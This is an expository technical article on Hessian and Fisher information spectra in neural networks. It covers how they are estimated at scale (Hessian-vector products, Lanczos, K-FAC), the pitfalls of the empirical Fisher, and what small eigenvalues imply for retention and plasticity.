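# Hessian and Fisher information spectra as indicators of which parameter directions a trained network can still change

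## What the Hessian and the Fisher matrix measure in a trained network

The Hessian describes how a neural network's error on a set of data responds to small changes in its parameters, and the Fisher information matrix describes how its predictions respond. Each matrix has one row and one column per parameter. Its eigenvalues, called its spectrum, rank directions of parameter change from those with a large effect to those with almost none. Engineers use approximations of these matrices to speed up training and compress networks. Researchers also use them to predict how further training will change a network, but disagree about what a very small eigenvalue means for those predictions.

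A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a single number that grows as the network's predictions on the training data get worse. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per parameter, and gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a short way against the gradient. Fine-tuning continues training a working network on new and usually narrower data, such as mathematics problems. It can cause forgetting, in which the network loses earlier performance or behaviour. A long series of fine-tuning rounds can also reduce plasticity, the network's ability to learn something new within a given number of steps.

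### The loss near a trained network

Write θ for the list of all parameters, Δ for a small change to them, and L for the loss. The standard second-order expansion is

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The entry of H in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j moves. When training has gone well g is close to zero, and the last term then decides what a small move costs.

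A direction is a unit vector v that specifies how to move all the parameters together. The eigenvectors of H are the directions that satisfy Hv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, it has as many perpendicular eigenvectors as there are parameters, and every change Δ is a sum of moves along them. A move of length s along one eigenvector changes the loss by about s·gᵀv + ½λs², so λ is the curvature in that direction. If λ is large, the loss climbs steeply on both sides of a minimum. If λ is near zero, the direction is flat, and if λ is negative, the loss bends downward. Since L is an average over a dataset, H is too, so the same network has a different Hessian on different data.

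### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has one input, one output and two weights in a row, so that the output for input x is w₁w₂x. Let the training data consist of one case, input 1 with target 1, and let the loss be half the squared error:

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Any two weights whose product is 1 fit the data perfectly. At (1,1), the gradient is zero and all four entries of the Hessian equal 1, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Moving along the eigenvector for 2, (1,1)/√2, raises both weights and so changes the output. Moving along the eigenvector for 0, (1,−1)/√2, raises one weight and lowers the other, so the changes nearly cancel in the product.

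A step of length 0.1 along the steep direction raises both weights to about 1.071 and the output to 1.146. The loss rises from 0 to 0.0107, while the second-order expansion gives 0.01. A step of the same length along the flat direction changes the weights to about 1.071 and 0.929 and the output to 0.995. The loss is then 0.0000125, which comes from fourth-order terms that the Hessian does not contain.

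The same pattern holds with more than two weights. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020) showed in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* that for a chain of m single weights, the Hessian at every perfect fit has one nonzero eigenvalue and m − 1 zeros. (Their loss has no factor ½, which doubles the eigenvalues.) They extended the count to linear networks whose layers are full matrices. If the input and output both have d dimensions, only d² independent directions lead uphill from a minimum, and at least a fraction 1 − 1/m of all directions are flat. In a ten-layer network, that is at least nine tenths. Many zero eigenvalues can therefore come from stacking layers alone, whatever the network has learned.

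### Splitting the Hessian

The loss of a network has two stages, since the parameters determine the outputs and the outputs determine the loss. The chain rule splits the Hessian accordingly:

H = G + R, with G = (1/N) Σₙ JₙᵀAₙJₙ

Here Jₙ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example n with respect to the parameters, and Aₙ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the full Hessian that remains if the network is replaced by its linear approximation in the parameters. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so G has no negative eigenvalues. The residual term R contains the second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the parameters, each weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output.

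In the two-weight example, G has rows (w₂², w₁w₂) and (w₁w₂, w₁²), while R has the error w₁w₂ − 1 in both off-diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. At (1,1) the error is zero, so H equals G. At (0,0) the error is −1 and G is zero, but H has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Looking only at G there would miss a direction in which the loss falls.

In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) bound the gap between H and G by the size of the network's remaining errors, so the gap closes at a perfect fit. Many researchers prefer G even where the two differ. In *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, Martens (2014) speculates that G has a good record in optimisation for two reasons. First, negative curvature cannot persist for long in a loss that has a lower bound, so it is a poor guide to the loss further away.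 Second, no example contributes negative curvature to G, so examples cannot cancel one another, which makes G easier to estimate from a sample.

These measurements are local, so they would be of little use if the quadratic approximation failed after a few steps. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how far the approximation holds. They trained a language model of 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens (word fragments) and saved a copy after every tenth of the run. From each copy, they continued training on a quadratic approximation of the loss, built with G, and then evaluated the resulting parameters on the true loss. They counted the approximation as accurate while it predicted the true decrease in loss to within 10%. With 1,024 sequences per training step, it stayed accurate for 0.3% of the total token budget when they started a tenth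 of the way through the run, for 1.9% from the halfway point, and for the full 10% tested from the nine-tenths point. Smaller batches gave worse results at the halfway point and similar results near the end. A quadratic model therefore describes a nearly finished network fairly well. However, the test covered only continued training on the same kind of text, so it doesn't show how far the approximation holds when fine-tuning on other data.

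### The Fisher matrix and changes in the model's output

Most modern networks output probabilities. A language model, for instance, assigns one to every possible next token. Write p(y|x) for the probability that a network with parameters θ gives to output y on input x. The Fisher matrix is

F = average over inputs x, and over outputs y drawn from the model, of ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ

where ∇ takes the gradient with respect to the parameters. The inputs come from a dataset and the outputs come from the network itself, so F needs no correct answers.

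Its meaning comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The divergence from the old model to the changed model is the average, over outputs drawn from the old one, of log p(old) − log p(changed). Expand log p(changed) to second order in Δ. The first-order term contains the average of ∇log p under the model. That average is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and it is zero because the sum is always 1. In the second-order term stands the average of −∇²log p, which equals ∇log p ∇log pᵀ − ∇²p/p, and the last piece averages to zero for the same reason. What remains is

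KL(old model ‖ changed model) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

An eigenvalue of F measures how quickly the model's predictions change, to second order, as the parameters move along its eigenvector. This change has no first-order term, so the description holds at any θ. The Hessian by itself describes the change in loss only where the gradient is negligible.

F and G are often the same matrix, as *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi et al., 2025) explains. F can also be written as an average of JₙᵀBₙJₙ, where Bₙ is the expected Hessian of the loss with respect to the network's outputs when the answers are sampled from the model. If a network uses softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities σ and trains on cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct answer, then Aₙ = diag(σ) − σσᵀ. This doesn't depend on the correct answer, so averaging over answers changes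 nothing, Bₙ equals Aₙ, and F equals G. The same holds for squared error when one treats the output as the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance. Martens extends the result to a wider family of distributions and adds that F and G coincide only if the softmax counts as part of the loss, not the network. Standard language models use softmax with cross-entropy, so F and G are equal for them.

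With two possible answers and a single raw score, Aₙ reduces to σ(1 − σ). This is 0.25 when the network gives each answer a probability of 50%, and about 0.01 when it gives one answer 99%. The eigenvalues can therefore shrink as the network's predictions become more confident, even if its scores remain just as sensitive to its parameters.

### The empirical Fisher

Many programs compute something slightly different under the same name. The empirical Fisher takes the outputs yₙ from the dataset instead of drawing them from the model:

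F̃ = (1/N) Σₙ ∇log p(yₙ|xₙ) ∇log p(yₙ|xₙ)ᵀ

F̃ is not a sampling estimate of F, because the recorded answers do not come from the model's distribution. Kunstner and colleagues show that this causes a problem with squared error, where F̃ weights each example by the square of its remaining error. In the two-weight network at (1,1) the error is zero, so F̃ is the zero matrix and both directions look flat, even though F still has the eigenvalue 2. Large networks can have a similar problem, since they often fit their training data almost exactly. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning papers call the Fisher matrix.

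Replacing the exact Fisher matrix with the empirical one can do little damage in practice. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares several versions of the matrix inside elastic weight consolidation. This method protects old skills during new training by penalizing each parameter for moving away from its old value, in proportion to its diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix on the old data. On CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, split into five tasks of two classes each, average accuracy at the end was 84.9% with the exact Fisher diagonal, 83.3% with the empirical one and 69.5% with no protection. The 1.6-point gap between the exact and empirical versions is modest given standard errors of about 0.7 points. On an easier benchmark of handwritten digits, every version reached about 99%, but the best penalty strength differed by orders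 of magnitude between the exact Fisher and a common batched shortcut. Absolute eigenvalues from papers that used different versions therefore can't be compared without care.

### Retention and learnability

Saying that a network "can still change" in some direction can mean two things, which require different measurements. One is retention, meaning that the network can move in that direction without losing its old behaviour. Measuring retention requires the curvature on the old data, whatever the new task is. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) study the retention of safety behaviour in language models, such as refusing harmful requests. They compute the Fisher matrix F on examples of that behaviour and assume that the original model already matches the desired responses there. To second order, a fine-tuning change Δ then lowers the log-likelihood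 by ½ΔᵀFΔ. They call directions with no curvature locally benign.

A direction can be flat on average over the old data and still matter a great deal for a few examples. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue that each memorised passage produces sharp curvature in a direction of its own, so when curvature is averaged over many examples, these directions are flatter than the ones all the data share.

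A direction is learnable if training on new data will move the network along it, and predicting this requires the gradient and the curvature on that data. Where the loss is quadratic, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, limits η, because above 2/λ_max the steps overshoot and grow. With η = 1/λ_max, 37% of the distance remains after a thousand steps along a direction whose curvature is a thousandth of the largest. Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, accordingly measure the Hessian at the start of each new task and count training as successful only if the loss falls below a tolerance within a fixed number of steps.

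If a direction v has eigenvalue zero in G for squared error, then Jₙv = 0 for every example n. A small move along v therefore leaves the outputs on those examples unchanged to first order, and the gradient on those examples has no component along v. This makes the move harmless if the examples are old data, but if they are new data, it means the gradient won't move the network along v.

Suppose the two-weight network is at (1,1) and must now output 2 for the input 1. The new gradient is (−1,−1), so gradient descent raises both weights equally, along the direction with curvature 2 on the old data, and the old answer is lost. The gradient has no component along (1,−1), the direction that is flat on the old data. The full Hessian of the new loss at (1,1) is the identity matrix, with curvature 1 in every direction, because the error is no longer zero and the residual term contributes again. The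 same weights therefore have no flat direction on the new data. The conflict is total here because both tasks use the same input. In a large network with different inputs, the new gradient may have a sizeable component in directions that are flat on the old data, and elastic weight consolidation relies on this.

Some researchers interpret a small eigenvalue on old data as a sign that later training can move the network in that direction without harming what it has learned. Others, who look at the start of a new task, interpret a small eigenvalue as a sign that the network has almost lost the ability to learn in that direction. Sceptics doubt that a spectrum measured at one point supports either conclusion, partly because rescaling the weights of some common networks can make a minimum arbitrarily sharper without affecting how well the network generalises, as Mulayoff and Michaeli note, citing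 earlier work.

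## How the spectrum of a billion-parameter network is estimated

The Hessian of a network with a billion parameters is too large to compute its eigenvalues directly. It has 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up about four million terabytes as 32-bit numbers, and the time needed to compute the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Researchers instead either estimate the spectrum from products of the matrix with vectors, which can be computed without storing the matrix, or replace the matrix with a simpler one that fits in memory. Small eigenvalues are hard to estimate with either approach, because the first resolves them last and some of the simpler matrices used in the second do not have them at all.

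### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv has one entry per parameter, so it takes no more memory than the gradient. One way to compute it is to take the dot product of the gradient g with v, which gives the slope of the loss in the direction v, and then differentiate that number with respect to every parameter. This gives Hv because v is constant and H is the derivative of g. For example, in the two-weight network with L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², taking v = (1,0) gives gᵀv = (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂, whose derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are w₂² and 2w₁w₂ − 1. At w₁ = w₂ = 1 both equal 1, so Hv = (1,1), which is the first column of the Hessian at that point. Computing Hv takes a few times as much computation as the gradient, however many parameters there are.

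The second differentiation requires a record of how the software computed the first. Standard systems for training very large models split every layer across many GPUs and discard this record. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) keeps it by placing whole layers on different GPUs of one machine, which leaves most of the GPUs idle at any moment. One Hessian-vector product for a 70-billion-parameter language model took three hours on eight GPUs.

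The other way is to compute two ordinary gradients at slightly shifted parameters and subtract:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε

The step size ε has to balance two errors. The formula averages Hv over the segment between the two points, so a large ε mixes in curvature from elsewhere. This adds an error of about ε²T/6, where T is the size of the gradient's third derivative along v. When ε is small, the two gradients are nearly equal and their difference is mostly rounding error, which adds about u‖g‖/ε, where u is the relative precision of the arithmetic. The total error is smallest near ε = (u‖g‖/T)^(1/3), where it is proportional to u^(2/3).

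Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimate that the finite-difference step ε should be between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² in 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves an error of about 10⁻⁵. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, they estimate a step of about 0.1 and an error of about 10⁻². Smaller steps worked better in their experiments on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, where the isolated large eigenvalues stood out clearly only when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻² the estimated spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, with no outliers. A badly chosen step can therefore produce a spectrum that looks reasonable but contains little information about the network.

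Finite differences need only two gradient computations per Hessian-vector product and work with the standard systems for splitting models across GPUs. On a model of 32 billion parameters, finite differences on eight GPUs took 22 seconds per product with a batch of 80 sequences, while HessFormer took 90 seconds with a batch of 32. Products with the Gauss-Newton matrix take about as long as products with the Hessian. In *Deep Curvature Suite*, Granziol, Wan and Garipov (2019) measured 26.5 seconds for one and 27.9 for the other on a single GPU, for an image network of 15 million parameters.

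### The Lanczos algorithm

Repeatedly multiplying a vector by H stretches it most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The Lanczos algorithm, which dates from 1950, uses this to compress H into a small matrix with similar eigenvalues. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector q₁ of length 1.
2. In round j, compute z = Hqⱼ and record αⱼ = qⱼᵀz, the curvature along qⱼ.
3. Subtract from z its components along qⱼ and along the previous vector qⱼ₋₁.
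4. Record the length of what remains as βⱼ, divide by it to get qⱼ₊₁, and start the next round.

After m rounds, the numbers αⱼ go on the diagonal of an m × m matrix T, and the numbers βⱼ go directly above and below the diagonal, with zeros everywhere else. An ordinary computer can quickly find the eigenvalues of T, called Ritz values, which approximate eigenvalues of H.

After m rounds, the Lanczos algorithm returns m estimates of eigenvalues, called Ritz values, which spread over the whole spectrum and settle first at its two ends. Granziol and colleagues prove that these are not, in general, the m largest eigenvalues, and illustrate this with a matrix of side 1,000 whose eigenvalues they chose. After 5 rounds, the algorithm had captured the largest and smallest eigenvalues and the big cluster at zero, but it had missed outliers near 20 and 30 and all but one of the negative outliers. After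 30 rounds, it also reproduced the shape of the main mass of eigenvalues.

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the full spectrum by giving each Ritz value a weight. The random unit vector that starts the Lanczos process has, on average, 1/n of its squared length along each of the n eigenvectors of H. The weight of a Ritz value is the squared first entry of the matching eigenvector of T, and it approximates the starting vector's total share along eigenvectors with nearby eigenvalues. Multiplying the weight by n therefore gives a rough count of the eigenvalues that the Ritz value represents. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) explains that the m Ritz values and their weights give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree 2m − 1 when each eigenvalue is weighted by the starting vector's share along its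 eigenvector. This is the highest degree that m points can guarantee.

Granziol obtained ten Ritz values for the 70-billion-parameter model on text from Wikipedia. The lowest was −82,222, with a weight of 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, which corresponds to one or two eigenvalues. A single Ritz value of 0.0145 had a weight of 1.0000, so it represented nearly all of the 70 billion directions. On news text, the corresponding value was 0.000001. Granziol concedes that one cannot tell from such a run whether the eigenvalues near zero are exactly zero or just small.

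Random starting vectors introduce some error, but it is small for large matrices. Granziol and colleagues ran the algorithm on the 15-million-parameter network with two different vectors and got 6.8885 and 6.8891 for the largest eigenvalue. Meterez and colleagues also found that a single random vector was enough, and that extra matrix-vector products were better used for more rounds than for more vectors.

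Ghorbani and colleagues checked the method on a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough to compute every eigenvalue exactly. With 80 rounds, the estimate matched the exact answer to about 14 decimal places. This accuracy applies to a smoothed spectrum, in which they replaced each eigenvalue with a narrow bell curve of standard deviation 0.003. Eigenvalues much smaller than that cannot be told apart from zero, so the test gives little evidence of accuracy in the tail. The method was also slow on ResNet-18, an image network, where the computation for one random vector took about half as long as training the model.

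### Lost orthogonality and false eigenvalues

In exact arithmetic, subtracting the last two vectors in step 3 makes the new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Rounding errors gradually destroy this property, so directions the algorithm has already handled reappear and it finds the same large eigenvalues again. These copies, which researchers call ghosts, use up rounds that could have found smaller eigenvalues.

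Granziol found several ghosts within 25 rounds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and recommends staying below 20 rounds. Meterez and colleagues found that accuracy broke down around 100 rounds, regardless of precision. These figures need not conflict. According to Granziol and Juarev, ghosts appear only after the algorithm has settled on an eigenvalue, and it settles sooner on eigenvalues far from the rest.

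Storing all the earlier vectors and subtracting their components from each new one fixes the problem, but it takes a lot of memory because each vector has as many entries as the network has parameters.

### How small an eigenvalue can be resolved

Meterez and colleagues give the rule that m rounds resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. This is because m rounds probe H only through polynomials of limited degree, and a polynomial of degree m on the interval from 0 to λ₁ can separate points near 0 only if they are at least about λ₁/m² apart. Eigenvalues below this scale cannot be told apart. The limit differs greatly between the two most ambitious measurements on language models.

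| | Granziol and Juarev | Meterez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 120 billion | 168 million |
| Rounds | 10 | 1,200 |
| Approximate resolution limit | λ₁/100 | λ₁/1,440,000 |
| Data for each product | WikiText-2, in sequences of 64 tokens | 10 million tokens |
| Earlier vectors | only those the next round needs | all, about 750 GB |

The run on OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter model took about 20 gradient computations on its dataset. Granziol and Juarev do not report how long this took. Meterez and colleagues spread their stored vectors over 16 H100 GPUs. Their 1,200 products processed 12 billion tokens, four times as many as they used to train the network, so one spectrum took several times as much computation as the training. They repeated this for nine checkpoints and four matrices. Storing 1,200 vectors for a 120-billion-parameter model would take about 576 terabytes,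 which is why nobody has yet measured the tail of such a model's spectrum in this much detail.

The rule is probably too generous for the full Hessian, which has large eigenvalues of both signs. Meterez and colleagues saw wider error bands for the Hessian than for the Gauss-Newton matrix. They suggest that the algorithm has to resolve both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the middle, which halves the effective number of rounds. If so, the ten-round limit is closer to λ₁/25. Granziol's figures for the 70-billion-parameter model fit this. On the Wikipedia text, the smallest Ritz value by magnitude, excluding the one near zero, was about 4,200, or one twentieth of the largest.

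Ten rounds are too few to distinguish a direction with a thousandth of the largest curvature from one with no curvature. This matters for plasticity because gradient descent can still make useful progress along the first direction.

To check their estimate of the spectrum's tail, Meterez and colleagues recovered artificial spectra with known eigenvalues and compared estimates from 10 million and 100 million tokens, which did not differ significantly. They found that storing the vectors in 16-bit precision reduced accuracy. Granziol and Juarev found bfloat16 good enough, but they judged this mainly by the large isolated eigenvalues, which are easier to estimate.

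The choice of text can also change the spectrum. When Granziol measured Pythia-12B's spectrum on the Pile, the model's training data, the negative eigenvalues disappeared with a larger sample. On Wikipedia text, large negative eigenvalues remained at every sample size Granziol tried.

### Approximations that fit in memory

Many applications need a matrix they can store or invert, and Lanczos runs do not provide one. The simplest substitute is the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which contains the average squared derivative of the log-probability for each parameter. Elastic weight consolidation uses it to decide which parameters to protect. Keeping only the diagonal assumes that parameters do not interact. In the two-weight network at (1,1), the diagonal of the Fisher matrix gives the identity, with eigenvalues 1 and 1 instead of 2 and 0, so it does not show the flat direction.

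Diagonal entries also make the spectrum of a larger matrix look narrower than it is, because every diagonal entry of a symmetric matrix lies between the matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalues. In the artificial matrix that Granziol and colleagues built, the eigenvalues ran from about −10 to nearly 60, but the diagonal entries all lay between 3.3 and 5.3. The approximation missed the large cluster of eigenvalues at zero.

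K-FAC, which Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, keeps the interactions within each layer and drops those between layers. Consider a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, and let b be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to W is then baᵀ, and the layer's block of the Fisher matrix is

F_W = average of (bbᵀ) ⊗ (aaᵀ)

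where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with a copy of the second multiplied by that entry. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

F_W ≈ B ⊗ A, with B = average of bbᵀ and A = average of aaᵀ

For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, the exact block has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the K-FAC factors A and B together have 34 million. The eigenvalues are also easy to compute. If u is an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue μ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue ν, then uvᵀ is a direction of change for W with eigenvalue μν. This gives an approximate eigenvalue for every such direction in the layer, including those in the far tail, which is why Merullo and colleagues use K-FAC when they edit weights according to curvature.

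K-FAC can be inaccurate because it replaces the average of a product with a product of averages. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with input a and backpropagated gradient b, and the data contain two cases, one with a = 2 and b = 0 and the other with a = 0 and b = 2. The weight's gradient ba is zero in both cases, so the true eigenvalue is 0. K-FAC multiplies the average of a², which is 2, by the average of b², also 2, and estimates the eigenvalue as 4.

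The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, fixes this. It keeps the directions uvᵀ but replaces each μν with the average over the data of (uᵀb)²(vᵀa)², the squared gradient along that direction. This average is 0 in the example. Each corrected value is the true curvature of the layer's block along its direction. However, K-FAC's directions are generally not the exact eigenvectors, so the corrected spectrum is still somewhat narrower than the true one.

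Another approach keeps all the interactions within a block but reduces its dimension. Springer and colleagues flattened the gradient for each weight matrix in a language model into a vector with d² entries, then multiplied it by a random matrix of plus and minus signs to get a vector with only 4,096 entries. Such projections roughly preserve the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. The researchers then built a 4,096 × 4,096 Fisher matrix from the shortened gradients. The projection can preserve the large eigenvalues well when there are few of them, but the smaller matrix has only 4,096 eigenvalues, so it cannot show how millions of small ones are distributed.

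### How the sample limits the rank

A matrix built from N gradients has at most N eigenvalues above zero, no matter how large the network is. To see this, write the matrix as

F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and multiply it by any vector x. The result is (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ(gᵢᵀx), a weighted sum of the N gradients. Everything that F produces therefore lies in the space that these gradients span, which has at most N dimensions. Any direction perpendicular to all N gradients gets an eigenvalue of exactly zero, even if a different sample would have shown curvature there.

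Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe completions from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, and found that the eigenvalues fell off sharply in every module of the model. They take this as confirmation that sensitivity to safety behaviour is confined to a few directions. But with one gradient per completion, at least 3,996 of the 4,096 eigenvalues had to be zero, so only the pattern among the first 100 can count as evidence. Those 100 eigenvalues would have been equal if the gradients had been equally long and perpendicular to one another. A steep fall among them therefore suggests that the gradients share some directions, or that a few gradients are much longer than the rest.

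The measurement also cannot test the supporting theorem, which says that if a layer's activations and error signals lie in an r-dimensional space, the rank of the layer's Fisher matrix is at most r·d, where d is the width of the layer. Since d is in the thousands for these models, r·d is far above the limit of 100 that the sample places on the measured rank. A better test would be to double the number of completions and check whether the eigenvalues drop to zero at a different point.

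*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) traces a vision-language model's outputs back to its training examples using a method that multiplies a gradient by the inverse of a curvature matrix, after adding a small constant to every eigenvalue so that the inverse exists. With 32 examples and about 600 million parameters, the empirical Fisher matrix left the gradient's direction almost unchanged (cosine similarity 0.987), because the added constant determined the result in nearly every direction. The project switched to EK-FAC, which uses the same kind of gradients but estimates curvature in the directions those gradients miss by assuming a Kronecker structure.

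The exact Fisher matrix has a looser limit on its rank because it averages over all possible outputs for each input. With a softmax over V possible tokens, each position in a text can contribute up to V − 1 independent directions. Meterez and colleagues used 10 million tokens and a vocabulary of 8,192, so the limit was far above the number of parameters.

### The case against the empirical Fisher

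The empirical Fisher, computed from recorded outputs, matches the true Fisher matrix only under special conditions. Kunstner and colleagues examine the usual arguments for using it.

The empirical Fisher is formally a Gauss-Newton matrix if one treats the probability of the recorded answer as the network's output and the negative logarithm as the loss. But the slope of the negative logarithm is not zero at any probability between 0 and 1, so the residual term that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out does not vanish even when the network fits the data perfectly. This removes the usual guarantee that the matrix approaches the Hessian.

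The more popular argument for using the empirical Fisher, which van de Ven traces in research on forgetting to Chaudhry and colleagues, is that a well-trained model's predictions match the data, so it makes little difference whether the outputs are sampled from the model or taken from the data. Kunstner and colleagues reply that this requires a model that can represent the true distribution, and enough data for its capacity. Suppose a network gives one of two answers a probability of 99%. Each example then has a weight of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 in the Fisher matrix. In the empirical Fisher, its weight is 0.01² = 0.0001 if the recorded answer is the likely one, and 0.99² = 0.98 if it is the unlikely one. If the unlikely answer turns up in 1% of cases, these weights average 0.0099, and the two matrices agree. If the network has memorised its training set, so that every recorded answer is the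 one it is confident about, the empirical Fisher is 99 times too small. Its small eigenvalues then reflect how well the network has fitted the answers, and the network's predictions may still be sensitive to changes in those directions.

The empirical Fisher can be a poor estimate of the true Fisher even when a model classifies well. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to data that satisfied the model's assumptions and to data that violated them. When the assumptions were violated, the empirical Fisher could be arbitrarily wrong even at the minimum and with plenty of data, although these models classified at least 85% of cases correctly, compared with 73% for the model whose assumptions held. Far from a minimum, using the empirical Fisher to adjust gradient steps sometimes produced steps almost opposite to those from the true Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that methods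 built on the empirical Fisher work because it measures how much the gradient varies from example to example, which can help to dampen noisy updates, rather than because it approximates the true Fisher.

They also see little reason to accept these problems, since sampling one output from the model for each input gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher matrix with the same amount of computation. Van de Ven reports that the empirical version still appears to be common in work on forgetting. *Complete-SVD* (2026), on compressing language models, defends it on the grounds that the correct label matters most for the loss.

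Springer and colleagues define the Fisher matrix with outputs drawn from the model, but they measure it on the dataset's completions. They assume that the original model already matches the desired responses, which would remove the difference if it were exactly true. The assumption probably holds only approximately, because the tested models did not write those completions.

### Testing whether layers are independent

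K-FAC, EK-FAC and the projected matrices treat the network as a set of separate blocks. Granziol and Juarev tested this assumption on the Hessian H, with one block per transformer layer. They drew a random unit vector v and computed Hv. For each layer, they set the entries of v outside that layer to zero, multiplied the resulting vector by H, and compared that layer's entries in the two products. If the layers were independent, the difference would be zero and the cosine similarity would be 1.

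On Qwen-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers, the prediction that assumes independent layers had an average relative error of 0.94 and an average cosine similarity of 0.31, using ordinary text from WikiText. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1, so this was hardly better than no prediction. On a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, fine-tuned to solve programming problems, the relative error was 1.21 and the cosine similarity 0.004, and only the last layer showed much agreement. The paper concludes that approximations that treat layers separately can fail catastrophically.

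The coding model's figures are weak evidence about the layers, and Qwen-0.6B's are more convincing. With a random vector, the part of Hv that comes from the layer itself should on average be perpendicular to the part that comes from the other layers, so the squared error and the squared cosine should add up to about 1. They add up to 0.98 for Qwen-0.6B but 1.47 for the coding model. Numerical noise would produce this pattern, because two independently noisy results differ by more than the size of either one and have no consistent alignment. The noise could come from the finite differences, since each masked vector has only about a twenty-fourth of the original squared length, or from keeping the model in training mode, which in some networks switches off random units.

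The Qwen-0.6B result shows substantial coupling between layers, although the imbalance is smaller than the error suggests. About nine tenths of the squared length came from the 27 other layers combined, but the layer's own block contributed about three times as much as the average other layer. A random vector weights each eigenvector by the square of its eigenvalue, so the largest eigenvalues dominate the test and the tail barely affects it.

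The test also does not apply directly to the Fisher matrix, because the Hessian includes the residual term R, which can link layers by itself. In the two-weight network at (0,0), with each weight as its own layer, both diagonal entries of the Hessian are zero and all of the curvature comes from the off-diagonal entries. An approximation that drops those entries would make the loss appear completely flat, although the true eigenvalues are 1 and −1.

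This cannot happen with the Fisher matrix, because it has no negative eigenvalues. For any change to a network with B blocks, the curvature according to the full Fisher matrix is at most B times the curvature according to its separate blocks. The two-weight network at (1,1) reaches this limit when both weights rise by the same amount, where the separate blocks give a curvature of 1 and the full matrix gives 2. With 28 layers as the blocks, a change with almost no curvature according to the exact Fisher blocks has at most 28 times as much according to the full matrix, which may still be very little.

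The blocks can overestimate curvature by a much larger factor than they underestimate it. If one weight rises while the other falls, the true curvature is 0 but the blocks give 1. Exact Fisher blocks can therefore identify directions that are flat within a layer, but they miss directions that are flat only because changes in different layers cancel out.

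## What measured spectra look like and how their small eigenvalues are summarised

In almost every trained network researchers have measured, a few eigenvalues are large and most are close to zero. Early work on image classifiers grouped the small ones together. In newer measurements on a language model, the small eigenvalues decrease steadily from one to the next over several orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to say how many directions are flat.

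### Image classifiers: a few outliers and a bulk

In 2016 and 2017, Levent Sagun and colleagues plotted the Hessian eigenvalues of classifiers with a few thousand parameters. Nearly all the eigenvalues were clustered near zero, in a group called the bulk. A few outliers were much larger, and there were often as many outliers as classes. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found the same pattern in VGG11, an image network with 28 million parameters, on several datasets.

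The link to the number of classes comes from how the Fisher matrix is built. For a softmax classifier, it is a weighted average of outer products of gradients, with one gradient for each image and possible label. With ten classes, these gradients fall into 100 groups, one for each pair of true class and possible label. If all the gradients in a group were identical, the matrix would be built from at most 100 distinct gradients and have at most 100 eigenvalues above zero.

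Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, attributes the bulk of the spectrum to variation among gradients within each group, and the other features to the group averages. The average over all groups gives one isolated largest eigenvalue, the differences between classes give nine more, and the differences between labels within a class give a small cluster of about 90. Papyan tested each attribution by subtracting the relevant part of the matrix and checking that the matching feature disappeared from the spectrum. The steepest directions are therefore those that change predictions for whole classes at once.

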